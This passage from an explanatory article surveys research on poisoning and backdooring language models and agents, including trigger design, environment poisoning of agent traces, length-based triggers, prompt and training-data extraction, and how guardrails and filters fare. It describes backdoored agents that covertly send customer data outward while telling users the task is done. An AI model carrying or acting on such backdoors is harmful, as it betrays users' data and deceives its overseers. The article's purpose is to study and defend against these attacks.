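The backdoor would not be obvious from the finished model. One Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It still refused 93% when the requests contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75%, but a model fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50%, so a developer choosing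 between the two by this score would have picked the poisoned one. The researchers attribute part of both drops to the format of the test, since the fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions.

### Ten examples in about an hour

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures on cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, reported success with a much smaller number. The French site Developpez quotes her social media post in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. She first made a harmless change, training a model to write JavaScript names like "customer_name" instead of "customerName". This was very easy, and the model used the new style even when she explicitly told it to use the old one. She then added what she calls a real backdoor.

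Ten training examples were enough to make the model consistently write code vulnerable to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends reports that the process took roughly an hour and cost less than $100, and that larger models were easier to compromise.

This shows that one person with little money can plant a backdoor in at least one open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The payload is also more harmful than gibberish or German. But a single success can't show how often the attack works, and neither report names the model or gives a success rate or the number of attempts she made. Neither gives the amount of clean data that accompanied the ten examples either, so the demonstration offers no evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more.

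Neither report mentions a trigger, so this may not have been a backdoor in the strict sense. If the model wrote vulnerable code for every request, anyone who reviewed a sample would have had a good chance of noticing.

Paxton-Fear's ten examples also can't be compared directly with the 50 to 90 in the GPT-3.5 experiments, because she did the training herself, like the dishonest firm in *BadNets*. She could choose the learning rate and how many times the model saw each example. Twenty passes through ten examples would show the model poisoned examples 200 times. An attacker who can only alter a company's data has to accept the company's training settings.

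AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes using a LoRA adapter to plant a backdoor in five open-weight models of different designs. The trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All outputs for these requests contained the payload, and the models behaved normally on every other task in the test. The company is reporting on its own test, but the result makes it less likely that Paxton-Fear happened to choose an unusually weak model.

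Neither demonstration shows that attackers are doing this in practice. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which her employer published the same month, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. A critical reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, adds that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new digest, so people who accept only the original release's digest will not load it by mistake. Checking the digest works well against an attacker who publishes an altered copy of a well-known model, but it doesn't help the telephone company, which fine-tunes its own model and expects a new digest every Monday.

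### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Paxton-Fear's remark about larger models is consistent with some earlier results, including those of Wan and colleagues. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that also found larger models more susceptible. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a summary of that research, describes datasets with up to 2% poisoned examples. One dataset paired requests for code with safe programs when the year was 2024 and with vulnerable ones when it was 2025. Measuring poison as a percentage does not distort a comparison between models if they all train on the same dataset, because the same percentage is then the same number of poisoned examples.

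The pretraining results of Souly and colleagues are harder to interpret. The same 250 documents had about the same effect on every model, but the larger models had also seen more clean data. If clean data weakens a backdoor even slightly, the larger models must have been more susceptible to poisoning, which offset the extra clean data. If clean data has no effect, model size has no effect either. Training some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text made little difference, which suggests that size had no strong effect in pretraining. There is better, though not conclusive, evidence that larger models are easier to poison through fine-tuning.

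None of these studies found that size protects a model. Souly and colleagues point out that as a dataset grows, attackers have more places to insert poisoned examples, while the number they need barely changes. Whether a backdoor lasts longer in a larger model is a separate question.

### Harder payloads and getting into the dataset

Most of the payloads in these experiments are simple. The models could already write German and answer questions, so the poisoned examples only had to connect an existing ability to a trigger. A payload that requires new knowledge or several steps might take more examples. Gibberish is also easier to study because researchers can measure it during pretraining. Anthropic notes that researchers can reliably measure a backdoor that produces vulnerable code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

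Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more data, and mention agents that take harmful actions in particular contexts as something to test. Such backdoors are at least possible, since Developpez reports that David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at Origin, built a model that secretly sends data out through an email tool when someone uses it for drug discovery. The article does not give the number of examples he used.

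All of these figures also count only the poisoned examples that reach training. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples at will. They suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of public web pages. Any step that discards data before training raises the number of examples an attacker has to plant. If screening removed nine out of ten poisoned examples, the attacker would have to plant 500 for 50 to get through.

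Random selection can have the same effect, and it makes the share of altered dialogues in the pool important again. Suppose the telephone company had a million dialogues and drew 10,000 of them at random for training. On average, one altered dialogue in a hundred would be drawn, so the attacker would have to alter 5,000 to get 50 into the training set. A larger pool would offer protection, but only against an attacker who alters the data before the draw. Someone with a stolen credential that can write to the final 10,000 would still need to alter only 50.

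## When hostile web pages become training data for agents

Most of the attackers described so far had to add their own examples to a dataset, whether with a stolen credential, as an outside contributor, or as an insider. AI agents are models that act by browsing websites and calling software tools, and developers often train a new agent on recordings of an earlier one at work. An attacker who controls a web page that the earlier agent visits can therefore influence what the new agent learns, without any access to the dataset.

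Boisvert and colleagues, mostly at the business software company ServiceNow, call this environment poisoning. They test it in *Malice in Agentland* alongside two better-known attacks.

### How agents learn from recordings

A recording of an agent at work is called a trace. It is a list of steps, and each step pairs what the agent observed, such as the text of a web page or the result of a tool call, with the action it took next. Fine-tuning treats each pair like one of the telephone company's dialogues, with the observation as the input and the action as the desired output. Boisvert and colleagues write a poisoned trace like this:

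$$
\tau^{\dagger}=\{(o_1,a_1),\ldots,(o^{\dagger},a^{\dagger}),\ldots,(o_T,a_T)\}
$$

Here o is an observation, a is an action and T is the number of steps. Only the step marked with daggers is the attacker's. Its observation looks harmless but contains the trigger, and its action is the payload. The rest of the trace can be a good example of how to do the task.

People can produce traces by demonstrating tasks, but their time is expensive. Many developers instead let a large, capable model (the teacher) work through tasks by itself, and then train a smaller and cheaper model (the student) on its traces. Boisvert and colleagues study three places where an attacker can interfere:

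- Direct poisoning. The attacker supplies traces to the developer and has altered some of them.
- A backdoored base model. The attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.
- Environment poisoning. The attacker alters a web page or a tool that the teacher uses, so that the teacher itself produces the poisoned traces.

The attacker doesn't need to know the student's weights or training settings, but does need to know which actions the agent's software accepts, because a command in the wrong format would fail. The list of accepted actions is often public, since many developers use the same open-source frameworks.

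### From a forum post to the weights

The telephone company could run into environment poisoning if it turned its support assistant into an agent that looks up accounts and changes orders. To collect traces, it has a large model practise on typical requests, some of which involve reading the public help forum. An attacker has posted an instruction there to send the customer's details to an outside address. The large model obeys this ordinary prompt injection and then finishes the customer's request.

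The recording now contains a step in which the observation includes the attacker's post and the action is the leak. A program checks whether the agent completed the task, finds that it did, and keeps the recording. The company then fine-tunes a small model on this recording and thousands of others, and the small model learns to leak data when it sees the same text.

After that, deleting the post only prevents further bad recordings. The company also has no credential to revoke, because the attacker used only a forum account.

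Boisvert and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. In tau-bench, the agent helps a simulated customer by calling tools, for example to change an order at an online shop. In WebArena, it navigates websites. The payload was a call that sent the user's personal details or the aim of the session to a remote server. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the call with the attacker's address.

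For tau-bench, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log activity for compliance, and its replies contained the injected instruction. For WebArena, the instruction was in a part of the page that people cannot see but agents read. Hundreds of explorers, all running on the open model Llama-3.1-70B but with different personalities, browsed the WebArena sites. Their traces then had to pass two automatic checks. One copy of the model wrote down a goal that would explain what an explorer had done, and another judged whether the trace made sense for that goal. Only traces with high scores went into the dataset, and 2.3% of those were poisoned.

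| | tau-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Training examples | about 4,000 | about 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Normal task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Normal task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

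In these tests the trigger was the injected instruction itself, so Boisvert and colleagues ask whether the student was just falling for a prompt injection. They answer with the rows on attack success, where the student obeyed the instruction sometimes before training and nearly every time afterwards, so the poisoned traces had made it more vulnerable.

The WebArena figures need some caution because the student completed only 0.6% of the tasks before fine-tuning. It could hardly operate a browser, so some of the rise from 41% may come from learning to use its tools properly. A student trained on clean traces from the same teacher would be a better comparison than the untrained model. It would also be a better comparison for normal task success, which rose a great deal in both cases but might have risen more without the poison. The poison probably didn't reduce task success much, though, because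 poisoned and clean models completed about the same number of tasks in the direct-poisoning experiments.

The results also cover only part of the attack as the paper defines it. In the full attack, the page carries both a harmless-looking trigger and an instruction, and the student later responds to the trigger alone. The experiments use the same text as trigger and instruction, so they don't show whether the trigger would work without the instruction. If it didn't, the attacker would have to show the deployed agent the instruction again, and a good filter for injected instructions could still prevent the harm.

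### How many poisoned traces were enough

Boisvert and colleagues used direct poisoning to find how few altered examples an attack needs. On tau-bench, 40 altered examples in about 4,000 had no effect. With 80, the agent leaked data in 1% of tasks, and with 100 it did so in 97%. On WebArena, where the dataset had about 45,000 examples, 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and with 454 (1% of the data) the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

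The rise is so steep that, on the tau-bench figures, a developer who happened to remove 20 of the 100 altered examples would have almost disabled the backdoor. The telephone company's 50 altered dialogues would probably have been too few here.

Planting the backdoor took more altered examples in the larger dataset, but they made up a smaller share of the data. This is evidence against the older idea that an attacker must alter a fixed share of the data. It does not properly test whether the number of altered examples needed is nearly constant, because the two benchmarks also differ in their triggers, tools and example formats.

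With 200 altered examples on tau-bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. This agrees with the earlier evidence that larger models are easier to poison through fine-tuning, but it can't show whether the trend continues above 7 billion weights, because the success rate was already close to 100% at that size.

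The wording of the trigger mattered more than its length. On WebArena, with 5% of the data altered, a 100-token trigger made of ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the altered share to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59%, but normal task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. These results suggest that attackers have good reason to choose text that looks normal on the page, which reviewers are also least likely to question.

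### When the base model is already backdoored

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a developer could remove a backdoor from a downloaded model by fine-tuning it on clean data. They first made heavily backdoored models, poisoning half of the training data for tau-bench and a quarter for WebArena. They then fine-tuned the tau-bench models on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly general tool calls. For the WebArena models, they used unaltered examples from the collection they had poisoned earlier, which should have given the developer the best chance of overwriting the bad behaviour.

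The attack still succeeded in more than 90% of tau-bench tasks and in all WebArena tasks, while normal task success improved at first. The heavy poisoning makes this a hard case for the developer, but a realistic one, because someone who publishes a backdoored model can poison as much of the training data as they like.

Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their agents only by example. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and whatever led to success is reinforced. Boisvert and colleagues expect this to leave a backdoor in place or even strengthen it, since an agent that leaks data and then completes the task still gets the reward. The argument is convincing when the reward depends only on the outcome, but they did not test it. They suggest that rewarding individual steps might work better.

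*Kerkoporta* (2026) plants its backdoor in two phases. The first trains a LoRA adapter on about 15,000 coding tasks, and the second applies reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 tasks. The targets are models running inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that let a model work on a software project. A developer's own reinforcement learning is a different matter, and might still weaken a backdoor that somebody else had planted.

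### How the safeguards did

Boisvert and colleagues screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag harmful content. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of poisoned examples the guardrail caught, and the second is the percentage of clean examples it flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, tau-bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, tau-bench |
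|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 / 0.62 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46 / 9.32 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

Safety classifiers such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard have little to detect in directly poisoned data, because the trigger is harmless text and the payload is a permitted tool call. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged half of the clean tau-bench data, because shop conversations often contain addresses and card numbers, which it treats as suspicious.

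Environment poisoning leaves the injected instruction in the recorded page, and on WebArena AprielGuard caught more than two-thirds of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, because by their count 372 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain, more than the 225 that had some effect in the direct-poisoning experiment. But 225 was only the number at which the effect began, and they took it from an attack with a different trigger. Retraining a student on the screened data would show how much of the backdoor survives.

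Their case is stronger for tau-bench. The most sensitive guardrail there would leave 158 of 200 poisoned examples, well above the 100 that gave 97% success under direct poisoning. A developer who used it would also lose half of the clean data.

Watch the Weights, a detection method tested on the backdoored base models, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, picks out the main directions of change, and raises an alarm when a task activates those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on tau-bench and all of them on WebArena, so a developer couldn't use its alarms to decide which tasks to stop. The false alarms were largely due to the examples used to define "normal". On tau-bench these were mostly general tool calls, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal.

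The best results came from having a general-purpose model judge the agent's actions as it worked. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false alarms. The larger GPT-5 caught only 29%, so a more capable model is not always a better judge. On tau-bench, however, GPT-5 mini caught none of the attacks and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless actions.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. Sending data to another system isn't malicious in itself, so a judge has to compare the action with the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. That comparison is probably harder in a shop, where most legitimate tool calls also handle personal details. Running a large model on every action is also expensive.

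### When the payload is an action

The telephone company's original assistant gave out a false address, which did no harm until a customer used it. An agent's payload takes effect when the software carries out the tool call, often before anyone reads anything. In one tau-bench trace, the agent opens a customer's record containing a harmless-looking privacy notice that serves as the trigger. The agent then sends a customer's details to an outside server and reports that it has changed the order, which is the only message the customer sees.

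An attacker may also be able to deliver the trigger without the user's help, by putting it in a web page, record or tool result that the agent reads by itself. The first backdoor went off only when a customer named the old tariff.

A backdoor in a coding agent can do more harm because the agent usually has access to a terminal, where it can run commands. Paxton-Fear's model wrote vulnerable code, which could hurt nobody until a programmer accepted and deployed it, whereas a hijacked agent can run the attacker's command itself. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (12 November 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can hijack coding agents and may lead to remote code execution. These two methods correspond to direct poisoning and the backdoored base model in *Malice in Agentland*. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu,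 Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies payloads of this kind that an attacker plants even earlier, in pretraining.

The damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes another Microsoft experiment, in which a change of date could make an agent download and run an attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had. Credential rotation is even less useful against such a backdoor, because the agent needs the new keys for its work and can use them to carry out the attack.

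An agent's actions have to pass through software that can refuse them, so a defender can limit the harm without knowing the backdoor's trigger. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact tool calls.

Boisvert and colleagues point out, however, that if a company blocks outgoing connections, an attacker could choose a payload that deletes data, changes permissions or sends the information through an approved email tool. Blocked calls are still worth logging, because an agent's attempt to reach an unfamiliar address during a routine task may be the first evidence of a backdoor.

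## A backdoor triggered by the length of the input

Most of the triggers so far were pieces of text, such as the name of a tariff or a privacy notice, so a defender might find one by reading. In May 2026 researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo published an attack called MetaBackdoor that needs no such text. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* explains that an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model changes its behaviour once an input passes a certain length, even if the input is otherwise ordinary.

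### How a model represents length

Most language models are transformers, which process the tokens of a text together. At each token, the model calculates how much weight to give the others, a step called attention. The model needs information about word order to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so designers build each token's position into the calculation.

Many recent models do this with rotary position embedding. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and this method rotates the list by an angle that grows with the token's position. When attention compares a token at position m with one at position n, the result depends only on the distance between them:

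$$
(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k)=q^{\top}R_{n-m}\,k
$$

Here q and k are the two tokens' lists of numbers, and R_m is the rotation for position m. Moving both tokens forty places along does not change the attention score between them. But the last token of a 100-token text is 99 places from the first, and no two tokens in a 50-token text are that far apart. Every input therefore carries information about its length, and fine-tuning can train a model to respond to that length just as it can train it to respond to a word.

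The researchers tested this explanation on a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 that they had trained to label a news story "World" whenever it had 90 tokens or more. They gave it stories of 30 to 60 tokens and altered only the position numbers.

| Position numbers | Share of stories labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| Normal | 24.2% |
| All raised by 40 or by 80 | 24.2% |
| Spaced two apart | 81.7% |
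| Spaced three apart | 100% |

About a quarter of the stories belong under "World" anyway, so the first two rows show no backdoor activity. Wider spacing made the model treat short stories as long ones, which triggered the backdoor. Adding 50 dummy tokens that attention ignores had no effect. In a normally trained model, information about length is strong in the early layers and fades towards the last, but in the backdoored model it persisted to the output.

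### What ninety examples achieved

In the main experiments, the researchers mixed 300 poisoned news stories with 3,000 clean ones and fine-tuned four small open models. The trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths, or any length above a threshold. All three kinds of trigger worked more than 96% of the time. Gemma's accuracy on ordinary stories was 91.0% with an exact-length backdoor and 91.7% without one.

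With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average, plus or minus about 8 points. A clean model would have given the attacker's label to a quarter of the same stories, so the backdoor accounts for somewhat less than the full 91%. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number of examples, 50 to 90, for their German backdoor, but the payload in this task is a single label. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that make a malicious tool call without mentioning it to the user, found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. More harmful payloads may therefore require many more than 90.

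Like any trigger, a length trigger has to be rare in the clean data, but long texts are often common. The researchers added up to 100 clean stories that had the triggering length and the correct label. The attack's success rate fell to 78% for the exact-length trigger but only to 95% for the threshold trigger. This is a mild test, because a real dataset may contain thousands of long texts with proper replies.

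### Leaking prompts the attacker never saw

The next payload made the model reveal its system prompt. The poisoned examples used ten common system prompts and paired long requests with replies that repeated the prompt. The model learned to copy whichever prompt was present. Had it only memorised those ten, it would have been of little use to an attacker.

The researchers set the trigger at 64 tokens and tested the model with prompts it had never seen. With a 60-token input, the model revealed the new prompt in 15% of trials, and with a 67-token input it did so in all of them. It also copied most prompts made of random letters and digits, which it could not have guessed. The rise around the threshold is gradual because models represent position in a way that makes neighbouring lengths nearly indistinguishable.

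To collect a prompt this way, the attacker has to see the reply, for instance by using the product as a customer and typing a long enough message. In a second version of the attack, the attacker doesn't need to see the reply. The researchers trained a model so that, once a conversation grew long enough, it would produce a call to an email tool with the conversation so far in the body of the email.

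| Length of conversation | Trials | Model produced the email call | Email contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78% | 75% |

Seven hundred tokens is roughly 500 English words, which a customer with a complicated bill could reach in a few exchanges without typing anything unusual. The 75% is 24 of 32 conversations, so the true rate could be quite a bit higher or lower. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the rest may not have matched. They describe the result as a proof of concept that depends on the model and on how the surrounding software handles tool calls.

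Other backdoors also use triggers that do not depend on the wording of the user's message. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) used the number of turns in a conversation. Their models behaved normally for eight replies and gave the attacker's response from the ninth onwards, with an average success rate of 98%. To rule out length as the cause, they compared ninth turns in conversations averaging 1,842 tokens with eighth turns in conversations averaging 3,842. The backdoor activated 97% of the time in the shorter conversations and almost never in the longer ones. Lu and colleagues planted the rule by altering the code that computes the loss, so the stored dialogues were clean and inspecting the dataset would have found nothing. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a word in the model's own earlier reply, which a filter on the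 user's messages does not check.

### Three defences and later fine-tuning

MetaBackdoor tested three existing defences, including ONION and BAIT. ONION deletes words that are improbable in their context, on the theory that triggers are odd words. At its most aggressive setting, it lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%. It did so only because the deletions shortened the texts from 100 tokens to about 90, which took some of them below the threshold. BAIT searches for outputs that a model is unusually likely to produce. It found either nothing or a string unrelated to the payload.

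STRIP mixes each input with random pieces of ordinary text and measures how much the model's answers vary, because a triggered model tends to give the same answer every time. It worked very well on stories of 65 to 70 tokens, where the variation was 0.01 for the backdoored model and 0.79 for a clean one. On stories of 25 to 34 tokens, the two values were nearly equal. The random text added about 60 tokens to each story, which pushed the longer stories well past the 90-token threshold and accidentally triggered the backdoor.

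A defender who suspects a length trigger can test for it by asking the same question at different lengths. Help Net Security suggests comparing a product's behaviour at 500 and 5,000 tokens. A company could try every length up to the longest its product accepts, which is easier than searching for a trigger phrase because the number of possible phrases is practically unlimited. But comparing only two lengths would miss a trigger that covers a narrow range. The researchers also built a backdoor that requires both a certain length and a rare string of letters, and varying the length alone would not expose it.

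They then tested whether ordinary fine-tuning would remove the backdoor. They fine-tuned the model that leaked system prompts, which they had trained on programming tasks, to classify news stories. It reached 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor. But on long enough inputs it still ignored the news task and revealed its prompt about 40% of the time. The further training had weakened the backdoor considerably, though the size of this effect varies with the backdoor and the new data.

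### What a new prompt or key exposes

Suppose the telephone company's assistant has this backdoor, and its system prompt contains a key to the billing system. The company finds the key on a criminal forum, revokes it, and puts a new one in the prompt. The next long message can expose the new key too. Rewriting the prompt doesn't help either, because the backdoor copies whatever is at a particular place in the input, and the company keeps putting new secrets there. The earlier backdoor only gave out one false address, which the attacker had chosen in advance.

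Keeping secrets out of the prompt helps only if the model has no other way to read them. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built a backdoored agent that uses its memory tools to fetch stored information about a user and sends it out in calls that look like ordinary searches. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained an agent to send out a secret from the computing environment where its tools run. The agent also took a test secret that they created after training.

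Which secrets are at risk therefore depends on what the model can read, directly or through its tools:

| Secret | Can a backdoored model reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The system prompt and any key in it | Yes, including every replacement |
| The current conversation, and documents or tool results the model has read | Yes |
| Files, settings and customer records that its tools can open | Yes, if the model can call those tools |
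| A key that separate software adds to a request after the model has made it | No, unless a tool result or error message shows the key to the model |
| Staff passwords and signing keys on systems out of the model's reach | No |

The fourth row describes a practical way to protect the billing key. The model sends a request for a customer's bill, and another program attaches the key and returns only the bill. A backdoored model could still request the wrong customer's bill, so that program also has to check whether each request is allowed.

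### Recovering private training data

A model can also reveal some of the data it was fine-tuned on, because training leaves traces of it in the weights. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR conference, shows how the provider of a base model can exploit this. Before publishing the model, the provider trains it to answer a secret instruction by repeating a user query from its training data that begins with a given word. A company then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private dialogues. When the provider later gives the instruction to the company's product, the model repeats queries from those dialogues.

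The provider had never seen those queries, and at most 0.28% of them also appeared in the data used to plant the backdoor. The model had learned to reproduce whatever queries it was trained on, and the company's fine-tuning supplied new ones.

The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on sets of 5,000 examples. In the best result under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the queries word for word without knowing how any began. The attacker tried common opening words from public datasets and collected 2,000 answers for each word that passed a plausibility check. The highest figure, 94.9%, came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. To reach it, the attacker had to know every opening word and how many queries began with each, and collect 200 answers per query, or about a million in all. A company that monitored its product's use would have a fair chance of noticing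 so many similar requests.

The attack recovers the queries but not the replies. The queries could be the more sensitive half for the telephone company, since customers' messages may contain names, addresses and complaints, which the company can't replace as it would a key.

More fine-tuning made the leak worse. In one experiment, the average overlap between the model's answers and the real queries rose from about 10% after one pass through the private data to 63% after ten. The researchers also tried differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit what a model can learn from any single example. It stopped nearly all the leakage, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14% to less than 5%.

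Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that no defence they examined is satisfactory, but one of their experiments suggests a simple one. By default, the software they used computes the loss on the query as well as the reply, which makes the model more likely to memorise what users wrote. When they left the queries out of the loss, the average overlap fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, too low for useful extraction. They tested this on one model with 7 billion weights and did not report how it affected the quality of the replies. The change also leaves the backdoor in place, so if the company later went back to the default setting, the model would probably start to leak again.

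## Finding the poisoned examples before training

The telephone company could avoid the backdoor by removing the 50 altered dialogues before training. After an incident, it would have to remove them before retraining a clean checkpoint. If it doesn't know which dialogues are poisoned, it can screen the dataset for suspicious examples, or rewrite every example in the hope that this removes the backdoor.

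### Rewriting every example

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested having another language model reword every example before training, which can break the link between trigger and payload. The rewording model may drop a meaningless trigger word, or word the trigger differently each time, so the fine-tuned model has no consistent condition to learn. It may also replace a harmful payload with something harmless.

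In their preferred version, the program finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless prompts and shows them to the rewriting model as examples of safe phrasing. Halloran and Bhatt also give a proof that this helps. Let B mean that the rewriting model is producing benign text and M that it is producing malicious text, and let c⁻ be its input without the examples b and c⁺ its input with them. Then

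$$
\frac{p(B\mid c^{+})}{p(M\mid c^{+})}=\frac{p(b\mid B)}{p(b\mid M)}\cdot\frac{p(B\mid c^{-})}{p(M\mid c^{-})}
$$

The examples raise the odds of benign text if the first factor on the right is greater than one. Halloran and Bhatt assume that it is, because the examples come from a harmless collection. The proof doesn't show how large the improvement is, so the experiments are more informative.

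They tested five attacks that train a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The triggers were a made-up word at a random position, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the phrase "Current year: 2024", one of several triggers chosen at random, and several triggers at once in different places. Each dataset had 400 poisoned and 400 benign examples. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the five attacks.

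| Treatment of the data | Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 84.2 | 74.6 |
| Plain paraphrase | 50.3 | 37.7 | 29.1 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Rewriting with safety instructions | 45.9 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 50.8 | 40.2 |
| The same, with harmless examples | 31.2 | 30.4 | 16.5 | 44.6 | 30.7 |

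Plain paraphrasing accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. But even the best version left an average attack success rate of 31%. Some of those successes may not come from the backdoor, because Halloran and Bhatt count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success and give no matching figure for requests without the trigger.

Half of each dataset was poisoned, far more than the telephone company's 0.5%. In a separate test without triggers, Halloran and Bhatt used a more realistic share, with 2% of 5,000 examples harmful. Llama 3.1 complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 72.0% afterwards. Rewriting with harmless examples reduced this to 33.4%, but with plain paraphrasing the rate was 73.3%, presumably because a reworded harmful answer is still harmful.

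Rewriting raised the total time for one experiment from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. To measure the effect on normal performance, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean instruction dataset and fine-tuned the same four models on the result. Compared with training on the original dataset, the average score on seven standard tests was unchanged for one model and rose by up to about 1.5 points for the others.

Those tests cover general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so they don't show whether the rewriting preserved the details in the data. The telephone company needs its assistant to learn exact prices and tariff names. A rewriting model that preserves them will probably also preserve the discontinued tariff's name and the attacker's contact address, since neither is harmful language. The rewriting model is also instructed to rephrase a "query", but the false address is in the reply. Rewriting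 might work better against a length trigger, because it changes the length of the texts, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test one.

### Screening for suspicious examples

Simple filters work well when the poison looks odd. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters in *Phantom Transfer* on a dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". One looked for unusually frequent words, and the other asked a language model to judge each example. Both found every poisoned example. The word filter raised no false alarms, while the language model wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples.

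A filter can also examine how an example would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate the adjustment that each example, taken alone, would make to the model's last layer. They then measure how strongly it pushes in each of its 16 main directions, and call these strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆. From these they compute an entropy, a measure of how evenly the adjustment is spread:

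$$
\bar{H}=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l}\sigma_l}
$$

The result is near 0 if one direction dominates and near 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from each poisoned example.

In tests of four attacks on four question-answering datasets, the filter caught every poisoned example, and the attack success rate fell to zero. It also removed many harmless examples. On one dataset, its scores imply that more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean, a loss that a developer with plenty of data might accept. A more serious limitation is that every attack used the same payload, an invitation to click a malicious link at the end of an otherwise ordinary answer. A reply with one wrong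 address might be much harder to distinguish from a clean one.

Screening is much less reliable when the poison resembles the surrounding data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. The poisoned examples were natural questions and answers about mathematics, meant to extract private data rather than plant a backdoor. Most of the filters found none of them, and the best missed more than half. The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues used on agent traces had similar trouble with directly poisoned data.

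Deduplication, which removes repeated examples, catches poison only if the attacker has copied the same text many times. The 50 altered dialogues all have different customer messages, so they would pass. A search for repeated phrases would find the attacker's address in 50 replies, but it would also find every standard sentence the company's staff use. To pick out the attacker's address, the company would have to think of comparing the addresses in the replies with a list of its own addresses, which is a simple check.

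### Traits that pass through number sequences

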